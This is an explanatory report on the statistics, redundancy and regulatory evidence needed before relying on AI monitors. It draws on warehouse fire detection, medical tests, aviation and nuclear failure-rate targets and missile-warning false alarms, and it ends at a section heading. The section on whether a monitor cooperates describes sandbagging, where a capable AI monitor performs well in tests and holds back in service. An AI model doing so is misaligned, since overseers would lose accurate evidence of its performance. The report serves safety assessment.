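# Verification and redundancy requirements for relying on AI monitoring in high-stakes settings

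## What it means to rely on a monitor

A monitor watches a stream of data for a dangerous event and raises an alarm when it finds one. Smoke detectors and guards watching security cameras are both monitors. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, looking for tumours in X-ray images, early signs of infection in hospital records, weapons in camera footage and harmful output from other AI models. How much evidence people need that such a system works depends largely on what they stop doing once it is in place.

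### Aid and reliance

An organisation relies on a monitor once it removes staff, patrols, second readers or older sensors because the monitor is there. A warehouse owner who installs cameras with software that recognises flames, but keeps the night watchman, is using the software as an aid. If the software misses a fire, the watchman may still find it on his round, and if the software turns out to be useless, the owner has lost only the purchase price. The owner starts relying on the software after cutting the watchman's post. The software works as it did before, but a missed fire that might have burned for a few minutes before the watchman found it can now destroy the building.

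Removing the watchman also removed the owner's way of learning what the cameras missed. If the cameras now miss a small fire that burns itself out behind a rack, no one logs it, and their record starts to look better than it did before.

Research on automation uses the word "reliance" more narrowly, for the behaviour of individual users. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, define reliance as the tendency to take the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, and compliance as acting when the alarm sounds. Users who notice misses rely on the system less and go back to checking for themselves, while users who get many false alarms comply less readily and verify each one before responding. An organisation that abolishes a patrol makes the same assumption as a user who relies on the alarm, but it cannot resume checking as quickly.

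Human backup can weaken even when no staff are cut. Experiments reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* suggest that people who supervise an automated system check it less when it is highly reliable. In one experiment that varied the reliability, people caught more of the system's failures when it failed more often, but even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand. So a watchman who has seen the cameras work for three years is probably a weaker backup than he was in the first week.

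People's willingness to rely on a system is a poor guide to whether they should. Drnec and colleagues report that most users keep using automation as long as its errors are predictable and its error rate stays at roughly 30% or below. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a separate term, "dependability", which its 2022 glossary defines as the extent to which reliance on a system is justified.

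### The basic measures

Scoring a monitor requires ground truth, the best available record of what happened. A missed event is an event the monitor did not flag, and a false alarm is an alarm raised when no event occurred.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) reports how a medical test performed on 2,162 men who had a biopsy for suspected prostate cancer. The test was PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland, and the biopsy served as ground truth. At a cutoff of 0.08, the test flagged 489 of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer and 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it.

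- **Sensitivity** is the share of real events that the monitor detects: 489 out of 499, or 98%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-events on which the monitor stays silent: 263 out of 1,663, or 16%. The other 84% is the false-alarm rate.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alarms that turn out to be real events: 489 out of 1,889, or 26%.
- **Base rate** is how often the event occurs among the things monitored: 499 out of 2,162, or 23%.

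A positive result raised a man's chance of having the cancer only from 23% to 26%, even though the first figure above, taken alone, makes the test look excellent. Any error in the ground truth also affects these figures, and Monaghan and colleagues say that, for simplicity, they treat the biopsy as correct in every case.

Evaluations of monitors that run continuously should also measure the time to detection, which is the delay between the start of an event and the alarm. A fire alarm that sounds after the roof has fallen in still counts as a detection in the statistics, even though it came too late to help. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends designing monitoring of AI systems to keep the mean time to detection as short as possible. But the mean can mislead. If a monitor catches nine fires within a minute each and the tenth after ten hours, its mean is about an hour,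 although none of the detections took close to that long. The mean also leaves out events that the monitor never detects, because they have no detection time.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a fire starts in the warehouse on one day in 1,000. The camera system detects 99% of fires and raises a false alarm on 1% of days without one. When the alarm sounds, the probability that there is a fire is only about 9%, because false alarms are about ten times as common as real ones.

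It is tempting to answer 99%. Counting gives a different result. In 100,000 days there are 100 days with a fire, and the system detects 99 of them. There are also 99,900 days without one, and 1% of those, 999 days, bring a false alarm. That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, or about 9%. The general formula, which Monaghan and colleagues also give, is

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

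and with these numbers it comes to 0.00099 ÷ 0.01098, or 0.09.

Most of the alarms are false because fires are rare, not because the cameras are faulty. Quiet days outnumber fires by 999 to one, so even a small error rate on quiet days produces more false alarms than real ones. If fires were ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. At the original base rate, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 0.1% a day, for half the alarms to be real. Raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real.

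An alarm that is right 9% of the time still raises the chance of a fire about ninetyfold. Whether that is good enough depends on the response. One warehouse gets between three and four false alarms a year, which nobody will mind if someone only has to look at a screen, but the owner will switch the system off if each alarm floods the building with foam. A company with 500 such warehouses gets five false alarms every day.

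By the same arithmetic, overall accuracy, the share of all days on which the monitor was right, is close to worthless for rare events. The camera system is right on 99% of days, but an unplugged one would be right on 99.9% because it never raises a false alarm and the event is so rare.

Anyone relying on a monitor also cannot assume that its positive predictive value in one setting will hold in another. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide to gathering evidence for medical tests, works through a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. When half the people tested have the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but the figure falls to 19% when one in twenty has it. In computer security, the share of correct alerts can be far lower. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that measurements at one large site linked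 only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, to true attacks.

### Moving the threshold

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The choice of threshold is a tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms. In the prostate data, lowering the threshold from 0.08 to 0.05 raised sensitivity to 99.6% but reduced specificity to 3%, which means about 2 missed cancers and 1,610 false alarms among the men in the study. Raising the threshold to 0.15 on the same test reduced sensitivity to 72% and increased specificity to 57%, which means about 140 missed cancers and 715 false alarms. A claim about a monitor therefore has to give both sensitivity and false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because a monitor that always raises an alarm has a sensitivity of 100%.

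*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) puts the trade-off formally for monitors of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The monitor gives each step *t* of a model's output a safety score *s*ₜ and raises an alarm as soon as one score falls below a threshold λ. The false-alarm risk is

R(λ) = P(*s*ₜ < λ at some step *t*, given that the output is safe)

and it can only grow as λ goes up. (The score measures safety, so a higher threshold makes this monitor more eager, the reverse of the prostate test.) The words "at some step" matter for anything that runs around the clock, because every check is another chance to be wrong. If the warehouse cameras had a 1% chance of a false alarm every hour, and the hours were independent, the chance of at least one in a day would be 21%. A false-alarm rate without a unit of time says very little.

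Designers of safety alarms usually lean towards catching everything. In this fail-safe approach, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes it, the threshold is so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm, most alarms are false, and operators come to respond late or not at all. Psychologists call this decline in response the cry-wolf effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether these were fairly reliable or not, and some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

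A large volume of alarms can itself cause reviewers to miss real events. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who had to work through tens of thousands of alarms about disease data with no good way to rank them. They grew tired and missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in indicators that the screen did not show first. For the people a monitor protects, an alarm that nobody acts on is equivalent to a miss. If a monitor has 99% sensitivity and staff respond to 80% of alarms, real and false alike, the combined sensitivity is about 79%. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends that operators set and document their tolerance for false alarms and misses and count each, which at least makes the tradeoff a deliberate choice.

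### Redundancy, independence and diversity

No threshold removes both kinds of error, so people who watch for serious dangers add more detectors. Whether that helps depends on three properties that are easy to confuse.

Redundancy means having more than one way to detect the same event. Two identical smoke detectors on a warehouse ceiling are redundant because if the sensor in one burns out, the other still works. Detectors are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. If both smoke detectors draw power from one circuit, a blown fuse disables both, and giving each its own battery removes that link. Diversity means building detectors differently so that they are less likely to fail together. Alcohol burns with little smoke, so an alcohol fire could trip a heat sensor but not the smoke detectors beside it, even if their batteries are fresh.

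The blown fuse and the alcohol fire are both common-cause failures, in which a single fault or condition defeats several detectors at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which gives guidance on digital reactor controls, warns that a shared defect can stop redundant equipment from acting when it should or make it act when it should not. In the warehouse, dust from a grinding job could set off both smoke detectors.

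Software makes the problem harder because it is easy to copy. According to the NRC, the conditions that leave redundant equipment open to common-cause failure include identical copies of software, identical designs and unnoticed dependencies through shared resources. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots and other AI systems that act physically, adds shared calibration and shared communication links. Two servers running the same flame-recognition model provide redundancy if one server crashes, but both will miss a kind of flame that the model does not recognise.

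The IAEA points out that a fault in backup equipment may also go unnoticed until the equipment is tested, or until the main system fails and the backup has to take over.

### "Either may alarm" and "both must agree"

A system with two fire detectors needs a rule for combining their outputs. Under the "either" rule, the alarm sounds if at least one detector goes off. The pair then misses a fire only if both detectors miss it, so it catches more fires than one detector would, but a false detection by either one causes a false alarm. Under the "both" rule, the alarm sounds only if both detectors go off. This makes false alarms rarer, but the pair misses a fire whenever either detector does.

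Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the formulas. Write *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the two sensitivities and *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the two false-alarm rates. If the detectors err independently of each other, then

- "either": sensitivity = *s*₁ + (1 − *s*₁)*s*₂, and false-alarm rate = *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*f*₂
- "both": sensitivity = *s*₁*s*₂, and false-alarm rate = *f*₁*f*₂

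With two camera systems of the quality assumed earlier, 100,000 days containing 100 fires would on average go like this:

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Missed fires | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 99% | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Two, "either" | 99.99% | 0.01 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Two, "both" | 98.01% | 2 | 10 | 91% |

The "both" row may be a good choice where a false alarm is the greater danger. Where a missed event would be catastrophic, the doubled number of misses matters more than having fewer false alarms.

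These calculations assume that the two systems err independently, which Böttcher and colleagues describe as a common assumption that real tests may violate. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* sets out limits that hold whatever the dependence. The false-alarm rate under "either" never exceeds the sum of the two separate rates, here 2%, and the sensitivity under "both" never falls below the sum of the two sensitivities minus one, here 98%. These limits cap how much worse each rule can make results, but they don't guarantee any benefit. If the second camera system is an exact copy of the first and sees the same pictures, the two rules give the same results as the first row of the table, and the hundredfold drop in missed fires under "either" disappears. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, have little doubt that diverse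 components raise reliability, but they say engineers find it very hard to tell by how much and cannot simply assume independent failures.

Human checking follows the same rules. In a common arrangement, a person looks only at the cases on which the monitor has raised an alarm, so the pair works under the "both" rule. In the example, the person would look at only about 1,100 days out of 100,000 and could dismiss most of the false alarms, but would never catch a fire that the monitor missed and would occasionally dismiss an alarm about a real fire. To catch the monitor's misses, someone has to watch the original data, or at least a sample of it, without waiting for an alarm.

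### Three questions to ask of an AI monitor

Can it detect? Sensitivity, false-alarm rate and time to detection answer this, for the events and conditions in the test.

Relying on a monitor means expecting it to keep detecting as conditions change. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable features of a test, while granting that they can shift with the population tested. Stability is a strong assumption for a monitor that has learned from examples. The warehouse owner may change the lighting or begin to stock orange packaging, and the earlier test results then no longer reflect the conditions in the building. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that evidence gathered for one configuration does not automatically carry over after a material change, whether in the hardware, the software, the calibration or the behaviour of the people nearby. *An AI-Based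 Public Health Data Monitoring System* notes that many monitoring methods need retuning as the data shift. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends recalibrating thresholds on a regular schedule and after every major change.

An AI monitor cooperates if it uses its full ability and reports truthfully. The term describes only behaviour and does not imply motives or an inner life. A smoke detector has no way to hold back its ability, but a capable AI model might be able to tell a test from ordinary operation and perform differently in the two. Researchers call deliberate underperformance by an AI system sandbagging. A system that did its best in tests and held back in service would earn a high sensitivity score that did not reflect its performance in service. Adding a second copy of the same model would be weak protection, since whatever led one copy to stay silent could well lead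 the other to do the same.

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to be able to use it to judge both how safe the system is and how confident they can be in that assessment.

They also want the people who build the case to examine closely how much harm would occur before anyone noticed that the decision it supports was wrong, and whether anyone could still undo that decision. By that standard, the warehouse owner needs one case for installing the cameras and another for dismissing the watchman. The first can be short because the watchman is still there. The second needs a trustworthy figure for missed fires, which the owner cannot get by waiting, since at one fire in 1,000 days, recording 100 fires would take 274 years.

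## Failure-rate targets in aviation and nuclear regulation, and what testing can show

The warehouse owner would have to wait 274 years to record 100 fires. Aircraft manufacturers face a harder version of this problem, because regulators want the most serious failures never to happen in the whole life of a design. Regulators have set numerical failure-rate targets for decades, and researchers have worked out fairly precisely how much testing can help show that a design meets them.

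### The one-in-a-billion target

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades each way an aircraft's systems can fail by the harm it would cause. The scale below comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large passenger aircraft.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
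| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA calls the last row "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the failure to occur during the total operating life of all aircraft of one type.

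The one-in-a-billion figure came from a rough calculation. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde took severe accidents to occur about once per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under this guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. They do not consider the target unreasonable, since an aircraft has many critical systems.

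With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A low calculated probability is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX illustrate why. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the aircraft's developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in one sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Under the same rule, an organisation could not rely on a single AI monitor to prevent a catastrophe, however well it scored.

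A reactor's protection system rarely has to act, so nuclear engineers measure its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, give the requirement for Sizewell B, a British plant, as one in 10 million. For the EPR, a later reactor proposed for the UK, it was one in a billion.

For a monitor, each real event is a demand, so the probability of failure on demand is one minus the sensitivity. The warehouse cameras, with 99% sensitivity, fail on one demand in 100. The Sizewell B target corresponds to a sensitivity of 99.99999%.

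### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that engineers run a system for *n* hours and see no failures. If the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−λn). By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ *n*, or about 3/*n*

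To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours on average, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

The bound also applies to failures per demand. To show with 95% confidence that the warehouse cameras detect at least 99.9% of fires, the owner would need to observe about 3,000 fires with no misses. At one fire every 1,000 days, that would take about 8,200 years. Planted tests, covered in a later section, can supply events much faster.

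Engineers can run tests faster than real time, but this helps less when a system takes inputs often. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. If the system took one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the test would last about 16 months. But a flight-control computer reads ten or more inputs a second, and at that rate the same test would take over a million years. By 2011, cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests practical, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the doubt had shifted to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. The same doubts apply to testing an AI monitor by replaying years of recordings overnight.

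Finding and fixing faults does not get software to the required failure rate in a practical amount of time either. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trend to the level a flight-control system would need. Reaching it would require removing 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

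All these figures also assume a fair test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that engineers must sample test cases at random from the conditions of real use, judge every result correctly, and have grounds for thinking that the future will resemble the past. The simplest calculations also assume that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case even slight correlations between failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic. For example, a thousand hours of footage from one quiet aisle is much less evidence than a thousand hours from different buildings.

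### Even odds of lasting as long again

The 3/*n* bound says which failure rates are still believable after a clean run. People who rely on a system usually want to know something else, namely the chance that it will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini derive this for an observer who knows nothing about the system except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

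*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is one half. The chance of lasting ten times as long again is one in 11.

The formula gives a pessimistic result even for a system with a perfect record because a clean run of *n* hours fits many different failure rates. If the true rate is 0.1/*n* per hour, the system has a 90% chance of another clean run of the same length. If it is 3/*n*, the chance is 5%. The formula starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, gives more weight to those that fit the clean run better, and then averages over them. A different starting assumption would change the result somewhat. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble over how to represent ignorance, but no reasonable choice removes a gap of several orders of magnitude.

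Another figure that often appears in this literature, 115,000 years, comes from the even-odds argument. It equals a billion hours, the period of failure-free operation that would give an observer with no other information even odds of another billion hours without failure. The 340,000 years above is longer because it is based on a stricter requirement of 95% confidence in the rate.

Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* applies the argument to aircraft. Manufacturers can test for perhaps 100,000 hours, while an aircraft type may fly for a billion. Based on the test record alone, the chance of completing those billion hours without a catastrophic failure would be about one in 10,000. Yet regulators certify aircraft, and the safety record supports their decisions, so they must have evidence beyond testing.

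### Confidence that the design has no faults

That evidence comes from examining how engineers designed and built the system. A program with no dangerous faults never fails dangerously, no matter how long it runs. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express the idea as

P(survive *n*) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of independent demands, such as flights. *p* is the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and *q* is the probability that it fails on any one demand if it has such faults.

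Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and that if they are wrong, it will fail on average once in 10,000 demands. If it does have faults, its chance of surviving 10,000 demands is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. Including the 90% confidence that it has none raises the chance to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 94%. Over 100 million demands, a faulty system would almost certainly fail, but the overall chance of survival would still be about 90%, because a system with no dangerous faults would survive any number of demands.

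A 90% probability of having no faults is still not enough to certify an aircraft. As Rushby points out, if regulators accepted ten types on that basis, they should expect one of them to have faults. Regulators also need some assurance that a faulty system would fail rarely, which a feasible amount of testing can help provide. Because nobody knows *q*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use the value that makes the prediction worst. That value lies between the extremes, because a fault that causes frequent failures would have shown up in the tests, and one that almost never causes failures would hardly matter afterwards.

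Even with this pessimistic choice, prior confidence makes a large difference. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a car fleet that has run for a year without a failure. If engineers were 50% confident beforehand that the software had no faults, the chance of a second year without failure is above 80%. If they were 90% confident, it is above 95%. The uninformed observer could give it only 50%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this kind of worst-case calculation.

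Given strong prior confidence in a system, a failure-free record supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long, which is enough to proceed in stages. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a new aircraft type flies perhaps 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing is sufficient. The first year's record then supports a prediction for the second year, when more aircraft are flying. Bloomfield and Rushby note the safety engineer Philip Koopman's criticism that early passengers bear more risk than later ones, and reply that the risk must be tolerable at every stage and that only the estimate improves. The method also requires the system to stay the same, so a supplier that replaces the model inside an AI monitor every few months has to show why the old record still applies.

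Developers of the most critical aircraft software must meet 71 objectives, such as ensuring that every requirement is correct and that the code can be traced to a requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident that came from a failure to implement the safety requirements correctly. The accidents came from wrong or missing requirements. This record is impressive, but it doesn't translate neatly into a value for *p*. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives it an 11 in 12 chance, or 92%, of succeeding again. In 2011 they complained that nobody collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

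### Why learned components are different

Engineers write conventional software to meet stated requirements, and reviewers can trace each requirement through the design to the code. A learned component gets its behaviour from training examples, which set millions or billions of internal numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby say developers hope a system that works on those examples will also work on similar ones, but have no strong method to guarantee it. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this some way short of the understanding assurance needs. Rushby adds that reviewers have no proper statement of what the component should do, only the training data.

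Many AI monitors have known faults, so *p* is zero and only the second term of the formula remains. For example, flame-recognition software that misses 1% of fires has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of detecting the next 100 fires without a miss. Better documentation of the training process would not change that figure. The people relying on the software can reduce its miss rate, *q*, or add another means of detecting fires.

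### Assuring the AI or guarding it

Under what Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the AI itself worthy of trust through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this work but do not think it justifies a claim that failures will stay below a stated rate. They prefer the dependability perspective, under which developers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards. A guard is a simpler component that checks whether the system stays within safe limits and steps in if it does not. Because a guard is simple and has explicit requirements, engineers can examine it in the traditional way.

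Suppose that an AI fails on one demand in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that its guard has no faults. By a theory that Rushby developed with Littlewood, the chance that both fail on a given demand is then no more than about 1 in 100,000. The AI's failure rate can be multiplied by the 1% chance of a faulty guard because a guard without faults catches every dangerous failure, including those in conditions that are hard for the AI. The failure rates of two imperfect detectors can't simply be multiplied in this way, since both may fail on the same hard case.

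Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example is a drone that an AI flies inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system detects when the drone is about to leave the block, and a conventional guidance system can then take over. Neither depends on interpreting what the AI is doing. Nuclear plants apply the same idea in layers. An operating system runs the reactor, a limitation system corrects it if it moves towards unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system stops it if it crosses safety limits. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system. The other two make shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, less frequent.

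When the AI is the monitor, its guard is a simpler detector of the same danger. In the warehouse, this could be a sprinkler head that opens at a fixed temperature. It would act later than the cameras and soak the stock, but it does not have to recognise a flame.

A guard often has to perceive the world, though, and engineers turned to AI partly to do that job. A program that checks whether a self-driving car's planned move is safe needs data on where the pedestrians are. If that data comes from the car's own AI, the guard will miss any pedestrian the AI misses. Separate sensors do not necessarily solve the problem. Before an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018, its radar and laser sensors had detected her for more than five seconds, but the software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path.

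Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a last-second guard can work with much less information. It has only a few possible responses, mainly braking and swerving, so it has to detect an obstacle but not identify it. Designers can add a second AI layer with its own perception, which intervenes earlier and more gently, so that the last-second guard rarely has to act. They can also simplify the task, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

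They concede that this does not cover everything. The American Automobile Association found in tests that automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A guard that brakes for every unidentified object will also brake for harmless ones, such as cardboard boxes.

The reply is convincing where a simple sensor can detect a physical sign of danger, such as heat, pressure or an object in the road. It is much weaker for a tumour in an X-ray image or harmful text from a chatbot, which a simple sensor cannot recognise. In those cases the second detector has to be a person or another AI, and Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible way to show that two such detectors fail independently.

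### What regulators ask of AI components

AI is not exempt from the aviation target, because the FAA's requirement applies to equipment and systems in general as installed on the aircraft. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA rule behind the guidance, standardised the criteria for assessing them. Regulators have been working out which evidence could replace the missing design review.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA proposes to introduce AI in steps, starting where the risk is lower. It separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, because only the first kind stays the same as the version that engineers tested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its approach in more detail in a 2024 concept paper. It asks developers for "learning assurance", or evidence about the training data, the training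 process and how well the model handles new inputs, all for a defined set of operating conditions. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. Much of this belongs to the trustworthiness approach and is still open to the objection that good training evidence does not yield a failure rate.

Nuclear regulators put more emphasis on guarding against AI failures. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and their Canadian counterpart published joint principles for AI in 2024. They advise developers to consider how much autonomy the AI has and how much harm its failure could cause, and to design the surrounding system so that the plant can tolerate such a failure.

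The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require the backup to be independent of the main system. It also sets no failure rate and no amount of testing. A provider of a rare-event monitor could truthfully declare 99% accuracy even if, as with the warehouse cameras, an unplugged system would score higher. A single failure rate would be impractical because the Act covers many more kinds of product than aviation law does, but without one, standards bodies and providers must decide how reliable a system has to be.

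Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take the article's requirements into account in future aviation rules. For other systems, the 2024 text set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for most uses on the Act's high-risk list and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

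## Missile attack warning: two kinds of sensor and the faults they share

For most of the monitors discussed so far, a missed event is worse than a false alarm. In nuclear missile warning, either could be catastrophic, because a miss could leave a country unable to respond to an attack and a false alarm could lead its leaders to start a nuclear war. Nobody can measure how sensitive such a system is to a real attack, because there has never been one. The United States relies instead on two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects, and on people who compare their reports. This arrangement has handled thousands of odd sensor readings well. Its worst publicly known failures came from equipment that both kinds of sensor depended on.

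### From rocket plume to conference call

Much of what the public knows about the system comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated a series of false alarms. According to the report, a warning would develop in four steps.

1. Satellites detect the infrared radiation, or heat, from a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. The system compares it with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches.
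2. Ground radars then track the missile itself. They would pick up missiles from submarines within minutes of launch, and missiles from Soviet territory several minutes later.
3. Four command posts compare the data. In 1980 these were the US-Canadian air defence command (NORAD), Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and two centres serving the Pentagon.
4. If the data look threatening or merely ambiguous, the duty officers hold a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thinks a threat is possible, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would bring in the president.

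All of this has to happen fast because a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive sooner and destroy many of the radars and command posts.

Dual phenomenology is the requirement that two different physical effects confirm an attack. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can resemble a rocket plume in infrared satellite data, but radar will not find a missile there. A dead satellite falling out of orbit can resemble a warhead on radar, but it has no burning motor for an infrared satellite to detect. The sensors are diverse in the sense used earlier, and the "both must agree" rule applies before the gravest decisions.

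Less drastic steps need less confirmation. In 1980, one display showing missiles was enough for SAC to send its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, because the crews would have had only minutes to escape an attack and could not have launched one themselves without many further orders. Similarly, a warehouse owner could send a guard when either of two fire detectors goes off, but flood the building with foam only when both do.

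How the data reached the command posts mattered as much as the sensors. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars, Pave Paws, sent their data directly to all four command posts. NORAD also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three, so their officers could compare two separately computed assessments of a submarine attack. All other radar data went only to NORAD.

### Seven conferences a day

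Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over 18 months.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

That is about seven display conferences a day, with a possible threat to North America every three or four days. None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, so this stage had a positive predictive value of zero for attacks, which is unsurprising given how rare attacks are. The satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, and Hart and Goldwater call it "a continuing problem" to keep them from swamping the staff with irrelevant detections. The staff could cope because each stage removed most of what reached it and the early stages took little effort.

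The four threat assessment conferences had quite different causes:

- In October 1979, a radar picked up a rocket body in a low, decaying orbit and reported a launch and an impact point.
- In November 1979, simulated data got into NORAD's live computer system.
- In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected danger area for one of them looked unusual.
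- In June 1980, a computer chip failed.

Two of the four most serious alarms began in the computers and communications equipment, not in the sensors. NORAD's spokesmen thought such faults happened only two or three times a year, which would be about four in the whole period, although nobody had kept records before June 1980. If that estimate is roughly right, about half of the equipment faults led to a threat assessment conference, compared with 2 of the 3,850 events that led to display conferences. Comparing different sensors filters out the errors of one sensor, but not errors introduced after the data leaves the sensors, unless someone can still see the original data.

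The figures don't measure missed attacks. Engineers can test launch detection, because countries fire missiles for tests, training and conventional war. According to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, crews at the Colorado base that operates the warning satellites usually see between six and 20 missiles in a quiet shift. Deciding whether a launch is part of a nuclear attack on the United States is a separate task, and engineers have no real cases to test it against. Hayes also notes that no recent equivalent of the 1979–80 figures is public.

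### The simulated attack and the faulty chip

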